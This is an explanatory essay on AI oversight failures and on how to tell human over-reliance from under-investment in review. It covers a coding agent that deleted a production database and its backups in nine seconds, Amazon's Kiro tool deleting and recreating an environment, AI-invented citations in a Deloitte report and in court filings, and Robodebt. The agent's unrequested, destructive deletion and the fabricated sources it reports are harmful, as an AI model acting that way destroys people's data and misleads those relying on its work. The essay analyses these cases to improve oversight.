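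| Leaving it where the agent could read it | Only if they knew what it allowed | Yes, by moving it |
| Relying on backups in the same volume | Yes, Railway's documentation explained the risk | Yes, by keeping a copy elsewhere |
| The deletion itself | Not in time | No, it took nine seconds |

In *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), Crane says he was at his computer during the deletion and realised something was wrong when he started getting texts about systems going down. Watching more closely at that point would not have helped. The chances to prevent the harm came earlier, which suggests that both companies under-invested in limits and backups.

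Crane writes that every Railway token has full power over an account. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment. He concedes, however, that the design didn't make the right choice obvious. He also explains that Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours, while the route the agent used carried them out at once. Railway has since added the same delay to that route. It would have given Crane two days to undo the deletion.

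The table omits whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands, because Crane doesn't mention it. If someone approved the command, the investigator should find out what they saw. The command clearly showed that it would delete a volume, which the task didn't call for. But it identified the volume only by a code, so a reviewer couldn't have told from the command alone that the data were live.

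When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and listed the safety rules it had broken. Agents' accounts of their own actions are unreliable, so although Crane treats this answer as a confession, the investigator should use it only as a list of things to check. For example, the agent said it hadn't opened Railway's documentation before the deletion, and the log should show whether it had.

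### Deloitte's missing sources

People have far more time to act on errors that stay in a document for weeks. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review an IT system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited sources that don't exist (City AM, *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*). Deloitte admitted using generative AI and agreed to repay the last instalment of the A$439,000 fee, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025).

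Christopher Rudge, an academic, identified the errors. The department (DEWR) learned of his concerns from a journalist's enquiry, and emails it later released show an official asking Deloitte for an answer by the end of the day. Region reports that a corrected version, published on 3 October, removed more than a dozen of the errors.

Deloitte's staff could have found the problem by looking up the references, and the firm could have held the report back. This looks like over-reliance, though it may have been under-investment in oversight. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", without explaining why. It was over-reliance if a reviewer had time to check the references but trusted them because they looked right, and under-investment if the project's managers set aside no time for that check. Timesheets and the instructions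 to reviewers would help to distinguish the two.

Checking the references would have taken the firm little time. Looking up 200 references at three minutes each takes ten hours, a small part of the cost of a A$439,000 project. The department could also have checked a sample. If one reference in ten was invented, looking up 20 at random would take an hour and have about an 88% chance of finding at least one invented reference.

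Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025), one of the two main documents from the review, came out in a corrected version in September. The corrected version states that the changes didn't affect the findings. That may be true, but replacing the citations doesn't establish it, and someone would still have to trace each finding back to evidence that exists.

### Invented citations in court

A federal court in Oregon considered a similar correction in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* in December 2025. A filing had cited cases that AI had invented, and the corrected version left them out but kept the statements of law they had supposedly supported. The court called this a coverup rather than a correction, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Penalties and fees in the case came to about $110,000. By the same reasoning, when a source in a consultant's report turns out to be fake,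 someone has to find real support for the claim or remove the claim.

The lawyer who signs a filing can look up each case and refuse to file, so an invented citation usually points to over-reliance. Buying a specialist tool doesn't remove the need to check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found legal research tools drawing on real documents still invented material at rates of 17% to 33%. Newer tools may do better, but in April 2026, in the case of a lawyer who had used one, a US appeals court warned that the risk remains even with products from trusted legal companies.

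The lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a database of court decisions about such material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that it listed about 712 cases in late December 2025. By 12 October 2026 it listed 2,184. Of the 1,492 US cases, Vaquill counts 587 that involve lawyers and 885 in which people represented themselves. People without a lawyer may not have access to a legal database or know how to use one, so it is less clear that they could have noticed the problem.

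### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded repayment of supposed welfare overpayments, harmed far more people with much simpler software that used fixed rules and no AI. From July 2015 to November 2019, it raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", which spreads a person's yearly income evenly over the year.

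Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have been earning while claiming, and the system calculates a debt the person doesn't owe.

Staff had previously looked into such mismatches by hand, and the scheme removed most of that work. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission's description of the automation as extremely rigid, with no ability to depart from its defined steps. No person was involved in most individual debts, then, which points to under-investment in oversight. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, a lawyer sums up the Commission's message as a call for a human in the loop.

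A human reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would have approved these debts, because A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000. The fault was in the averaging rule, and to catch it a reviewer would have needed to see the person's pay for each fortnight and have the authority to cancel the debt or question whether averaging was lawful.

In January and February 2015, officials in the Department of Social Services warned the Department of Human Services, which was drafting the Robodebt proposal, that the law would need to change. On 20 February the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned that the law might need to change. According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, the Royal Commission found that the proposal Cabinet eventually received was misleading. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring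 urgent reform* describes how the scheme continued until 2019 despite numerous tribunal rulings against income averaging and several official inquiries.

The tribunals could see the problem but could decide only individual cases, and Cabinet, which had the power to stop the scheme, had a misleading account of it. An investigator should therefore find out who received each warning and what they could do about it. The Commission recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek a review, and that governments make the rules available to independent experts. Both measures would help people find a faulty rule, but rulings against it also have to reach someone with the power to suspend it for everyone.

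### Too many checks after an incident

After a loss, an organisation may add checks that cost more than the loss did. Suppose the shop's manager responds to the $900 mistake by requiring a second signature on all 5,000 monthly refunds. At two minutes each and $60 an hour, that would cost $10,000 a month. Even if the mistake would otherwise recur every month and the second signature always prevented it, the shop would save only $900 a month. If only 100 refunds a month go to an account other than the one the customer paid from, requiring a second signature on just those would cost $200 a month and be worthwhile if it caught more than about 22% of these monthly mistakes.

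Amazon appeared to provide a real example in March 2026, after several outages on its shopping website. The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* describes a briefing note under which junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. Amazon replied that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It said that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. However, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an early version of an internal document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that this reference was removed before the meeting.

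Other internal documents, which Business Insider obtained and NDTV summarised, describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems. Engineers had to document each change, get two people to review it, and use an automated tool that enforced the company's reliability rules. The reset could be consistent with Amazon's denial if these requirements applied to every change, whether or not it involved AI.

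The reset doesn't look like an obvious overcorrection, since it was temporary and covered only critical systems. One of the outages, which lost 6.3 million orders, followed a change that had skipped the formal approval process, so there was good reason to enforce that process. A second reviewer would help less with the outdated wiki, since both reviewers might rely on it. The reports date from the start of the reset and give no figures for the outages it prevented or the time it took. In June, Hembree (2026) reported in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon's top security engineer considered human approval unreliable when people have to give it repeatedly. That is a reason to measure the effects of such rules before making them permanent, but it doesn't show what happened during the reset.

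An earlier incident at Amazon's cloud computing business is a better candidate. In December 2025, engineers let the company's coding tool Kiro make changes to a service that helps customers track their costs. The tool decided to delete and recreate the environment, and the Financial Times reported a 13-hour interruption. Amazon replied that the cause was misconfigured access controls, not AI, and that the event was so limited that no customer enquired about it. The company still introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, among other safeguards. If the access controls were the cause, correcting them was the direct remedy, and peer review would help only if the reviewer examined those settings. Whether requiring peer review was an overcorrection depends on how much time the reviews take and what they catch, and Amazon reported neither in its reply.

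### What case reports cannot show

A published account may be out of date or come from someone with a stake in the outcome. Crane wrote his before Railway could tell him whether it could recover the data. Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway later restored the data from separate backups it kept offsite, and that Crane confirmed the recovery. Yet OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international incident database, lists "significant data loss", so anyone using such entries to count losses would record this one as permanent.

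News reports also leave out most of oversight's successes. The public would hear about one disastrous command that got through, whether reviewers had stopped 99 others or there had been no others to stop. An organisation can learn more from its own records if it logs the harmful actions that reviewers refuse as well as the ones they miss.

A failure rate can't be calculated from even a large collection of cases, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings lawyers made or how many invented citations escaped notice. Vaquill counts 361 US cases involving lawyers in Charlotin's database for 2026 up to 12 October. That would be 0.36% of filings if lawyers had made 100,000 with AI assistance in that time, but 0.0036% if they had made ten million. The rise in cases may partly reflect better detection, since more judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for fake citations, and Charlotin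 offers a program that finds them.

Hindsight makes all of these errors look easier to catch than they were. Once an investigator knows that a token led to a deleted database, leaving the token in a file seems reckless, but many developers may have done the same without harm. The shop's investigator may notice that the $900 went to a new account and conclude that Clara should have been suspicious. But if 100 legitimate refunds also went to new accounts that month, a rule against refunding new accounts would have blocked all of them to prevent one bad payment.

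The shop can test how obvious the error was by mixing the bad refund with ordinary ones and giving them to 20 reviewers who haven't heard about the incident. The reviewers should see exactly what Clara saw and have the same amount of time. If only three of the 20 reject it, most competent reviewers would probably have missed it too (the 95% interval for the catch rate is about 5% to 36%), and replacing Clara would do little to prevent the next mistake. If 18 reject it, the investigator should find out why Clara didn't. She may have been reviewing her ninetieth refund of the day, and the test would have to reproduce that workload before anyone could fairly blame her.
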